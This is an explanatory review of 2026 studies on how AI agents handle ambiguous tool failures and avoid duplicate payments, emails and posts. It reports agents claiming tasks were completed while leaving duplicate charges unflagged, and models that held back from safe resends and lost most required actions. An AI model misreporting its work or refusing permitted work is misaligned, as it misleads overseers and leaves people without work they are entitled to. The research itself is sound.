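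LIMBO records every effect in a ledger that the agent can't see, and an ordinary program compares this ledger with the task. An agent succeeds at the task if everything required is in place at the end and it has damaged nothing else. Exactly-once success also requires that the agent never performed an action too many times, even if it later undid the extras.

Li tested nine models from five companies in a minimal harness, little more than the basic loop of model and tools. Four of the models also ran in at least one of three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The study has 25,930 runs. Li could compare models and harnesses directly because they faced the same tasks with the same faults.

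### Which faults the models could handle

The table shows how often each model caused a duplicate in the minimal harness. The second column combines lost replies, server errors that hid a success, and batches that stopped halfway, all of which an agent can resolve by checking immediately.

| Model | A read-back settles it | Late commit | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
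| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

Li classes the first six as frontier models. When the only problem was a lost acknowledgement, these models caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they almost always checked before retrying. MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini caused one in 18% of runs. Li left GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

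The models did worse when a server error hid a success. The frontier models caused duplicates in 8% of runs and the two weaker models in 47%. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini sent an email, received a general server error and immediately sent the email again. The recipients got two copies, and the model reported the task as completed.

The frontier models did far worse when the request was still on its way, causing duplicates in 56% of runs. Checking before retrying didn't prevent duplicates. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to post an announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It looked at the list of recent posts, found no announcement and posted again. The original post then appeared as well.

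Waiting before the retry did not help either, because the agents waited for the wrong thing. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a delayed request caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a read-back that could be out of date, and they allowed for that delay but not for the request's own. With an email, and assuming a 30-second timeout, this could happen as follows:

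1. The agent sends the email, and the request times out after 30 seconds.
2. The agent waits two minutes, because the Sent folder can be that far out of date.
3. The email goes out 90 seconds after the agent sent the request. It may not appear in the Sent folder until 3 minutes 30 seconds.
4. At 2 minutes 30 seconds, the agent searches the folder, finds nothing and sends the email again.

Of the 84 agents that never repeated the delayed request, only 1% ended up with a duplicate or an unfinished task. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have since built a recovery system that does not retry just because a read-back is empty when the first request may still be running.

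Under redelivery, eight of the nine models had almost the same duplicate rate, 74% or 75%. Only a key on the original request can prevent these duplicates, so the rate mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's actions are unsafe to repeat and can't take a key. The same models would have a different rate on a benchmark with a different mix of actions.

When a request ended in a timeout or server error without having executed, agents still completed 99% of the tasks and caused duplicates in only 0.6% of runs, so the models didn't avoid duplicates simply by doing too little. They caused no duplicates in runs without a fault.

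### What the shares of explained variance mean

Li also estimated how much the model, the service's contract and the type of fault each contributed to the differences between runs.

| Factor | Faults that a read-back settles | Late commits and redelivery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Service's contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

These percentages are shares of an improvement in prediction. The calculation works roughly like this:

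1. Start with a formula that gives every run the same chance of a duplicate.
2. Add the model, the contract and the type of fault one at a time, and measure how much each improves the formula's fit to the results.
3. Do this for all six possible orders and average each factor's improvements. The order matters because factors can overlap, so one added later may have less left to explain.
4. Divide each average by the total improvement.

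*Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban, 2026) shows that for yes-or-no outcomes, such a share is one factor's part of the uncertainty that all the factors together explain. For faults that a read-back settles, the three factors together explained 51% of the uncertainty about which runs would have a duplicate. The model's share of that was 53%, or about 27% of all the uncertainty. For late commits and redelivery, the factors explained 72% of the uncertainty, and the contract accounted for about 58% of the total.

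The table therefore doesn't show that models cause 53% of duplicates. The shares also depend on what a study compares. In the experiment with production harnesses, Li used only four fairly similar models, and for faults that a read-back settles, the model's share fell to 39% and the contract's rose to 42%.

The 8% for the model also understates how much the models differed under late commits alone, where GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 72%. The model's share is lower because the same column includes redelivery, where the models barely differed. In one run, GPT-6 Astra avoided a duplicate by asking the operator instead of repeating a timed-out post. A model that knows when to stop and ask can therefore reduce duplicates even when a read-back can't show whether the action happened, as long as someone is available to answer.

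### Why actions without a read-back did better

The duplicate rates for different kinds of action show the contract's influence more clearly. The table covers the frontier models and combines all the faults in which a single request, or part of a batch, took effect but the agent received no confirmation.

| What the service offers | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action is naturally idempotent | 0% |
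| The action accepts a key | 1.5% |
| No key and no read-back | 13% |
| No key, but a read-back that is always current | 28% |
| No key, but a read-back that can be out of date | 31% |

An agent can do worse with a way to check its work than without one. When the frontier models had no read-back, they asked the operator in 87% of runs. The operator answered 15 minutes later, and by then a request delayed by 90 seconds had already taken effect. When the models had a read-back, they nearly always used it, and they trusted an empty result even if the request was still on its way.

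An out-of-date read-back can cause duplicates even when the request commits immediately. Li looked separately at runs where the request executed immediately but the reply was missing, and the agent checked before repeating anything. Duplicates occurred in 0.8% of these runs when the read-back was current and in 13.4% when it could lag.

The comparison suggests that an agent should ask a person, or wait longer, when the first request may still be running and the service doesn't accept a key. It doesn't mean that services should remove their read-backs. The 13% comes from a single kind of action, posting to X, which was the only one in LIMBO without a read-back. The result also relies on an operator who is always available and always right.

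For the supplier's invoice, these rates suggest that the email is more likely to go out twice than the payment. LIMBO's billing service accepts keys, and the frontier models attached one in 98% of runs where the service allowed it, without being told to. The email service doesn't accept them, and its Sent folder can be out of date.

### What agents reported, and what they were told

In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email. This isn't always the model's fault, because when a request is redelivered, the agent has no sign that it ran twice. But after a timeout, the agent could at least have listed the operation as uncertain.

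The agents did not seem more careful with actions they couldn't undo. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an irreversible action without checking in 9.6% of runs and a reversible one in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance.

Removing the sentence that asked for every action to happen exactly once made a real difference when Li reran the same tasks on six models.

| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
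|---|---|---|
| A read-back settles it | 12% | 22% |
| Late commit | 58% | 71% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 75% |

For faults that an agent can resolve by reading back the current state, most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, compared with a rise from 4% to 7% for the frontier models. People rarely add such a sentence to an instruction. A company that only tells its agent to pay an invoice, email the supplier and delete the draft should expect results closer to those in the last column.

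Accurate documentation also reduced duplicates. When Li removed the notes on how far each read-back could lag, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% on a matched set of runs. Adding a warning that an action was not idempotent didn't help, with duplicates at 24%. Apparently the models needed to be told how long to wait before trusting a check, but not that repeating the action could do harm.

### Retries, advice and a guard in the harness

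Li tried several ways of reducing duplicates without changing the services. The table shows exactly-once success for four models over a range of faults.

| Change | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Five sentences of advice in the prompt | 78% | 77% | 77% | 67% |
| Automatic retries | 51% | 51% | 51% | 48% |
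| Harness checks before a repeat | 78% | 77% | 73% | 62% |
| Guard | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Harness knows every outcome in advance | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% |

Automatic retries were the only change that did serious harm. The harness resent a request up to three times after a timeout or server error, without telling the model, and average exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. Every lost acknowledgement on an action that wasn't safe to repeat caused a duplicate before the model could check anything, so the strongest model did hardly better than the weakest. When the harness retried only after clear refusals, success rates stayed within a percentage point of those without any change.

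The prompt advised the models to do much of what a careful engineer would do, such as checking before repeating an action and reusing the same key. This advice helped MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, but the stronger models mostly behaved that way already. A prompt to reflect after each error did not help any of the four models.

The guard is a small program in the harness. It adds keys where the service accepts them, checks whether an action has taken effect before allowing a repeat, blocks repeats that it can't check, and adds a note for the model when an outcome is unknown. It raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%, level with the stronger models.

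But the guard made GPT-6 Sol worse at handling late commits, raising duplicates from 50% to 71% of those runs. The guard's note included a statement that the harness would check before any identical retry. With this note in its context, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of the runs instead of 12%, and checked and then retried in 88% instead of 59%. The guard's own check couldn't detect a request that was still in transit, so it allowed the retry.

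Li concludes that a safety measure can displace a model's more cautious behavior if the model relies on it too much. GPT-6 Sol's change in behavior fits that explanation, but Li didn't isolate the cause. Li tested removing the guard's parts one by one, but only on the two models that the guard had helped most, and GPT-6 Sol was not one of them. For those two models, removing the note did not change the duplicate rate. Li suggests adding keys silently, or stating that an outcome is unknown without offering to resolve it.

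The last row of the table shows the best result any harness could achieve with these services. The harness was given the outcome of every request, including those still in transit, and blocked any repeat that would cause a duplicate. It still averaged only 87%, almost entirely because of redelivered requests on services that don't accept keys. A harness given only the outcomes so far reached 80%.

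### Adding keys to every service

Li then changed the services so that every action that wasn't already idempotent accepted a key. Each tool gained one optional field and a sentence explaining it. The models, tasks and faults stayed the same.

| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the action took effect | 21% | 6% |
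| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

Across all faults in this test, including those where nothing took effect, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached keys in 98% of runs, although nothing forced them to. When the guard also added keys, exactly-once success reached 99%.

This is the study's best evidence that the service matters, because Li changed only the contract. The shares of explained variance compare actions, such as charges and emails, that differ in many ways. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off their first request or changed it on the retry.

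### How long would the agent have to wait?

Li's proof about late commits leaves only one way to prevent duplicates without keys, which is to wait until the first request can no longer take effect late and then check whether it did. Li measured how well this works when the harness assumes different limits on the delay. The actual delay was either fixed at 90 seconds or varied from 40 seconds to two hours, with a long tail of slow requests.

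| Method | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Average time per run | Exactly-once success, long-tailed delay | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Assume 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Assume 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 min | Not tested | Not tested |
| Assume 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Assume 15 minutes | Not tested | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 min |
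| Assume 1 hour | Not tested | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys everywhere, with the guard | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, assuming a two-minute delay almost completely solved the problem and took less than a minute longer than doing nothing. It worked better than keys, because agents sometimes mishandled them.

With the long-tailed delay, waiting took much longer and worked less well. Even an assumed limit of an hour was too short for 18% of the delays in the test. A harness given the exact time each request would take effect reached 99%, but its runs still averaged 19.5 minutes, so part of the waiting time comes from slow requests rather than poor estimates of the delay.

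A long wait may still be acceptable for the supplier's invoice, which probably isn't due within the hour. It would be a poor choice for an urgent message to an engineer.

### Why the three production harnesses behaved alike

Duplicates occurred in 26% of runs with the minimal harness, 27% with Copilot CLI, 29% with Hermes and 30% with Codex CLI. The harnesses differed much more in token use. An average run used about 153,000 tokens in Codex CLI and 12,000 in the minimal harness. With keys on every service, GPT-5.6 Sol caused no duplicates in any of the four harnesses, down from 35–37% of runs with faults that can cause them.

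Li's conclusion that the harness barely matters holds for these three products, but not for harness design in general. Automatic retries, waiting and the guard are all harness features, and some of them changed the results by 20 percentage points or more. The three products probably behaved alike because none silently re-sent requests. If one had, it would have caused many duplicates after lost replies, where the strongest models had almost none. Li also gave all three the same instructions and, where possible, restricted them to LIMBO's tools, which removed some of the differences users would encounter.

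### How far the results carry over to real agents

LIMBO's rates measure what happens after a fault, not how often each kind of fault occurs. Suppose 1,000 requests take effect but time out, and the frontier models' average rates apply. If 950 only lost their replies and 50 took effect late, there would be about 33 duplicates. If the split were 500 and 500, there would be more than 280. Li chose the faults to cover many cases, so an overall figure such as 28% is not an estimate of how often agents duplicate actions in practice.

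Real services may also offer less than LIMBO's do. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. MCP's standard labels include a hint that a tool is idempotent, but none for whether it accepts a key or offers a way to look up an earlier request's outcome. About a quarter of the tools had no labels. A tool can still accept a key through its ordinary input fields, so the study doesn't show how many do. But an agent can't count on finding the option in a standard place.

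Several of the main results come from analyses that Li added after registering the original plan. They include the separate shares for the two groups of faults, the tests of waiting and of keys everywhere, and the removal of the "exactly once" sentence. The planned analysis combined all the faults and attributed 56% of the explained variance to the type of fault, 36% to the contract and 9% to the model. Li also predicted that the harness would account for at least 10% of the explained variance and that the guard would reduce duplicates to 2% or less with the original services, but both predictions failed. The unplanned test of keys is still convincing because it changed only one thing and the effect was large for every kind of fault. Smaller differences between models are less certain because the runs come from only twelve kinds of task.

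None of the tests involved a crash, a restored checkpoint or compaction. The tasks were short, with at most 40 tool calls in the minimal harness, so an agent that retried a request normally still had the original call, including any key, in its context. This may be why the agents almost never changed a key.

A later study, *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026), gives some reason to doubt that agents will always reuse the same identifier when they repeat an operation. It tested 17 cases in which an agent's code had failed after making some of its changes. The agent, running on the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to label each change with an identifier, and the harness ignored any change with a repeated identifier. Harm did not measurably fall, because the agent often gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote its code. The paper also cites an experiment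 by Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues in which agents recovering from a crash wrote new identifiers in 29 of 66 cases.

Their main study examined naturally occurring errors in recorded AppWorld runs, which stopped agents' code partway through making several changes. When some changes had demonstrably gone through, an estimated 25% of recoveries did harm (likely range 16% to 34%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in the sample repeated an earlier effect. The rest deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which an idempotency key would not have prevented.

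## Do agents choose well between retrying, checking, waiting and asking?

Several studies from 2026 counted both lost and duplicate actions, and some found far more lost ones. Most current models chose well when their instructions explained what counted as success and how the service handled repeats. With vaguer instructions, some of the same models left invoices unsent.

### What each option risks

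The table lists the agent's main options after a timeout.

| Option | How it could cause a duplicate | How it could lose the action |
|---|---|---|
| Resend with the same key | The service has deleted the key, or the first request had none | The service keeps returning an old error |
| Look for the effect, then resend if it is missing | The first request is still on its way, or the lookup is out of date | The agent mistakes another payment for this one |
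| Wait | The agent waits too briefly and then resends | The deadline passes |
| Ask a person | The person wrongly says that nothing happened | The person answers too late, or wrongly says that the action worked |
| Stop and report the outcome as uncertain | Someone repeats the action without checking | Nobody follows up |

Zhu and colleagues point out that waiting to resolve one step can use up the time another step needs. An agent can sometimes use the wait for steps that don't depend on the uncertain one. If the uncertain step is a payment, for example, the confirmation email has to wait, but unrelated steps can go ahead.

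### Judging a choice against every possible outcome

An agent can get a perfect score by always retrying if a test includes only requests that failed, or by never retrying if it includes only requests that worked. Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) avoids this by giving the agent the same response in two matched situations, one where the action took effect and one where it didn't. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) extends the design to requests that are still on their way and lookups that return out-of-date results.

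In RetryBench, the agent reads that a request timed out and that a lookup found nothing, and it makes a single choice. A simulator then plays out that choice in three situations that fit the same evidence. For the invoice, the supplier would get the following amounts:

| Choice | The first request never ran | It is still on its way | It ran, but the lookup is out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend with the original key | $500 | $500 | $500 |
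| Resend with a different key | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | Nothing | $500 | $500 |
| Report the payment as complete | Nothing, and the report is false | $500 | $500 |

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- The service guarantees that repeating this request with this key has no further effect.
- In every situation that fits the evidence, the first request has ended without an effect and can't take effect later.

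A retry that meets neither condition counts as a mistake even if it happens to work.

The tasks came from software development, such as creating an issue or posting a review comment. In the first experiment, the prompt explained how the service treats keys, warned that the lookup could be out of date, and gave the original request's key. Some versions also included a second key that offered no protection. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna responded to different descriptions of that second key, with 40 decisions per description.

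| Description of the extra key | Resent with the right key | Resent with the wrong key | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

The last two descriptions led to no duplicates, but with the last one, the model left 18 of 40 actions unresolved when it could have completed them safely. A test that counted only duplicates would not detect this difference. Three more phrasings of each kind gave similar results. Luna used the right key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the extra key a recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when the prompt described it neutrally.

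Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, used the right key every time. All the models ran with reasoning turned off, so Luna might do better with it on. A stray key could reach a real agent through a tool's log or a copied example, but the experiment doesn't show how often that happens. In Li's tests, where the context contained no misleading key, agents almost never changed the key on a retry.

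In a second experiment, the models had no key and were told little or nothing about how reliable the lookup was. GPT-5.6 Terra retried in 93% of its decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76%, although neither could know that the first request had ended. Together, they chose "wait" only once in 768 decisions. Both retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. Liu and colleagues don't count these retries as violations, because the prompt had not explained the risk.

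A single cautious decision is weak evidence of how a model will behave over a whole task. In a supporting experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions, but in Li's tests it caused duplicates in 65% of runs with a late commit. Liu and colleagues offered "unresolved" as one of a few choices and ended each test after one decision. Li's agents could make up to 40 tool calls, so a model could hold back at first, then look again, find nothing and resend. The two studies also used different tasks and settings.

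### Agents that hold back too much

*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) tested agents on simulated services for sending invoices, opening tickets and charging payments. Each test started after a request had timed out, and the request had either never run, already gone through or not yet arrived. The agent could check the request's status, send it again or reverse it. The status check was accurate, and the service recognised repeated keys even while the first request was running, so resending with the original key was always safe.

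When the request had never run, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna completed the action in 39 of 576 runs and lost it in the other 537. Neither model caused a duplicate in any of the three situations, but an agent that did nothing would also have avoided duplicates.

Retinraj then added two sentences to the instructions, and the models completed the action in all 576 runs. The first sentence defined "exactly one" as one final effect, not one attempt. The second told the models to check the status, check again if the request was still running, resend with the same key if nothing had happened, and stop if it had worked. A follow-up experiment tested the sentences separately, again with requests that had never run.

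| Added to the instructions | GPT-6.1 Sol, out of 144 | GPT-6 Luna, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Definition only | 144 | 132 |
| Procedure only | 144 | 144 |
| Both | 144 | 144 |

With the original instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol made one call per run on average and completed nothing. A resend would have succeeded, so these calls were presumably status checks. The checks apparently showed that the action had not happened, but the model still didn't resend. The success of the definition suggests that the model had treated "exactly one" as a limit on attempts.

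Li's instructions also asked for each action exactly once, yet agents completed 99% of the tasks in which a request had failed without executing, so the ambiguous phrase can't explain the whole difference between the studies. The results might also differ because Li tested different models at their default settings, whereas Retinraj used low reasoning effort and started each test after the first request. Defining the phrase still seems worthwhile, since it takes only one sentence.

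The follow-up didn't test whether the new sentences encourage agents to resend too early. In the earlier runs with both sentences, GPT-6 Luna violated the procedure six times by trying to resend after reading that the first request was still running. It used the original key each time, so no duplicate resulted. Retinraj then replayed those six attempts on a simulated service that checked keys only when a request arrived. When no other safeguard blocked them, all six caused duplicates because the delayed original later went through without a second check.

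Some error messages in these tests contained malicious advice, such as an instruction to use a different recipient. Neither model followed the advice. But in the follow-up, GPT-6 Luna completed eight fewer of 72 missing actions when the message was malicious, both with the original instructions and with the definition alone. Many tests shared the same few message templates, so chance could explain the difference. Three Claude models made no errors in 720 runs, but all those runs included both clarifying sentences.

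### When advice helps

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested whether advice helps an agent finish a task after a tool fails. The agents ran on LangGraph and CrewAI in an isolated copy of GitLab, a system for hosting code and tracking issues. They had to read files, create one issue, write a report and verify the result. The test harness prevented duplicate writes, so the study mainly measured unfinished work.

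An agent that tried to finish too early received either a neutral reminder to take another turn or a list of unfinished steps. The list ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. Compared with the neutral reminder, the list lowered the success rate by 8.33 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, did not change it for GPT-4.1 mini and raised it by 1.06 points for GPT-4.1. The last two figures are inconclusive because some results are missing.

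GPT-4o mini failed with the list but succeeded with the reminder in 20 cases, all of which involved a limit on how often it could send requests. With the list, it stopped calling tools and reported the task as incomplete, although the limit lasted at most five seconds. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, showed a similar pattern in a separate experiment. It did worse with the advice in 17 cases, all during bursts of server errors, and better in none.

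Gupta later tried telling the agent what the harness had recorded and what to do next. GPT-4o mini then left GitLab in the correct state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with neutral feedback. When the request had never gone out, it succeeded in 10 of 12 cases instead of 5. It also succeeded in five more cases where the write had worked but the agent hadn't seen the reply. In those cases the harness had received the new issue's number and could pass it on, which it couldn't do if the network had lost the reply. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model already completed every recoverable case that Gupta observed.

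Zhu and colleagues also found that specific advice helped. Their system lists every state that fits the evidence, such as "the charge went through" and "the charge is still on its way", and removes states as new evidence rules them out. It blocks any action that could cause a duplicate or another violation in a remaining state, however unlikely that state is. A planner then recommends one of the permitted actions, taking into account how long the service keeps keys, how late a request can take effect, whether a lookup is final, and whether the action is reversible.

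Two language models each handled the same cases with and without the planner's recommendations, giving 58 matched pairs of runs. With the recommendations, the agents reached a confirmed safe completion in 30 runs, compared with 9 when they had only the evidence. They also proposed fewer actions, 272 instead of 399. The system blocked unsafe actions in both conditions, so the benefit was that the agents finished more work.

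The planner may not have been necessary. In a separate test without language models, it completed 28 of 37 cases, and so did three simpler methods. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether recommendations from a simpler method would help the models as much. They gave the system a complete list of possible outcomes and delays, which a real payment service is unlikely to publish.

Gupta's first message told agents when to give up, and some gave up too soon. The more successful messages in both studies told the agent what to do next. That difference may explain why they worked better, but the studies used different models and tasks, so we can't be sure from this comparison.

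### Checking before every retry

A harness can also require a check before a retry. Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper around an agent's tools that works as follows:

1. It sends the request with an idempotency key.
2. If the result is a clear success or failure, it passes this on to the agent.
3. If the result is ambiguous, it waits and then checks whether the intended change is in place.
4. If the change is there, it reports success. If the change is missing, it resends with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, it waits and checks again.

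They tested it with Google's Gemini Flash-Lite in 300 simulated runs. At the highest fault level, duplicates fell from 72% to 20% in a task that included sending a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% in one that involved recording an invoice. At the lowest level, they fell from 20% to zero in the first task and from 32% to zero in the second. Each figure comes from 25 runs.

In Li's tests, a similar check barely helped three of the four models, probably because they already checked before retrying. Mansoor and colleagues had told their baseline agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the large reduction they found is an improvement over blind retries, not over what a careful model would do unaided.

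In a further comparison, an agent that checked and never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full wrapper and 58% for blind retries. The duplicate rates were 20%, 28% and 42% respectively, so success and duplicates add up to 100% in each case. This suggests that hardly any actions were lost. The test could therefore barely penalise an agent for not retrying, which makes the result weak evidence that agents should never retry. In Retinraj's tests, the same policy would have lost every action that had never run.

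The wrapper calculates its key partly from the agent's identity and the current time period. A retry in the next period, or from a restarted agent with a new identity, would therefore carry a different key. Saving the original key avoids this.

### When is it worth asking a person?

Asking takes up someone's time and delays the task. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) choose questions about unclear instructions by their expected value of perfect information, which is how much knowing the answer for certain would improve the expected result. An agent can use the same measure to decide when to ask about a payment.

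Suppose again that a missed payment costs $50 and a duplicate costs $500, and that the service doesn't accept keys. Before checking, the agent thinks the first request is equally likely to have worked or failed. The lookup misses a share *m* of the requests that worked, because it is out of date or the charge hasn't gone through yet. If the lookup finds nothing, the chance that the first request worked is *m*/(1 + *m*). The table uses these invented figures to show what the agent should do after an empty lookup if it can't ask anyone.

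| Successful requests the lookup misses | Chance that the first request worked | Better choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Resend | $4.95 |
| 10% | 9% | Either | $45.45 |
| 50% | 33% | Hold back | $33.33 |
| 100% (the lookup is useless) | 50% | Hold back | $25.00 |

The last column is also the most it is worth spending to learn for certain whether the request succeeded. If interrupting someone costs $10, the agent should resend without asking in the first row and ask in the other three. Asking costs more than it saves only if the lookup catches more than about 98% of successful requests.

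If the person gives the wrong answer one time in 20, the value of asking in the last row falls from $25 to $11.25. Asking may be worth nothing if the answer comes after the payment deadline. A company with many uncertain payments could reduce the cost of asking by having someone review them together once a day, provided none is urgent.

If the service accepts an idempotency key, the agent can resend the request with the same key at almost no risk, so asking only adds work and delay. Some models ask when they don't need to, as GPT-6-Luna did when Zhang and colleagues tested it on payments it was permitted to make.

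A duplicate does less harm if it can be reversed, so an agent has less reason to ask before retrying a reversible action. Mohammadi and colleagues' system accordingly lets reversible actions go ahead and holds back irreversible ones. This approach depends on the reversal working. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in agent software, and only 19 described a full recovery. Resuming from a checkpoint fully worked in one of 27 reports, and rolling back in one of 15. People probably post more often when recovery fails, so the true rates may be better. Hapuarachchi also found that none of the harnesses offered a way to compensate for effects outside the software. Unless a developer has built and tested a refund step, an agent should treat a payment as irreversible.

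### A procedure for the invoice

The findings suggest the following procedure, although nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. Tell the agent that success means one final effect, not one attempt. | Experiment: Retinraj |
| 2. If the service clearly refused the request for a temporary reason, wait as long as it asks and resend. | Experiments: Li, and the early stops that Gupta observed |
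| 3. If the first request had a key that is still valid, resend with that key. | Proof and experiment: Li |
| 4. Otherwise, look for the effect. If it is there, don't resend. | Experiments: Li and Mansoor and colleagues |
| 5. If it is missing, resend only when the first request can no longer take effect and the lookup is up to date. | Proof and experiment: Li, when the delays are known |
| 6. If the delays are unknown, ask a person when the answer is worth more than the interruption. | Mostly reasoning, because Li's simulated operator always answered correctly |
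| 7. If nobody can answer in time, choose the less costly error and report the outcome as uncertain. | Reasoning |

For the payment, the harness resends the saved request with its original key, PAY-118-1, until it gets an acknowledgement. It doesn't need to look up the charge or ask anyone first. If the key may have expired, the harness moves to step 4 and searches for the payment reference. The agent sends the confirmation email only after it has evidence of the charge.

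Most email services don't accept keys, so the agent checks whether it sent the email by searching the sent mail for the payment reference. Searching only for the supplier's address could turn up an older message. If the search finds nothing, the agent waits for as long as the email might take to go out, plus the time a sent message takes to appear in the search results, and searches again. If it doesn't know those delays, it asks someone or lists the email as uncertain in its final report. For a routine confirmation, a second copy may do less harm than interrupting someone, so the agent can send it again with the payment reference in the subject line. Resending is a poor choice if the message asks the supplier to do something, because the supplier might do it twice.

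When an agent can't tell whether it has already deleted a draft file, it checks that the file is still the same one and repeats the deletion request on the condition that the file's version hasn't changed. If the file is gone or a colleague has replaced it, the agent deletes nothing. The first request needs the same condition, because it may take effect late and delete a colleague's replacement. This approach is based on how conditional requests work, not on tests of agents.
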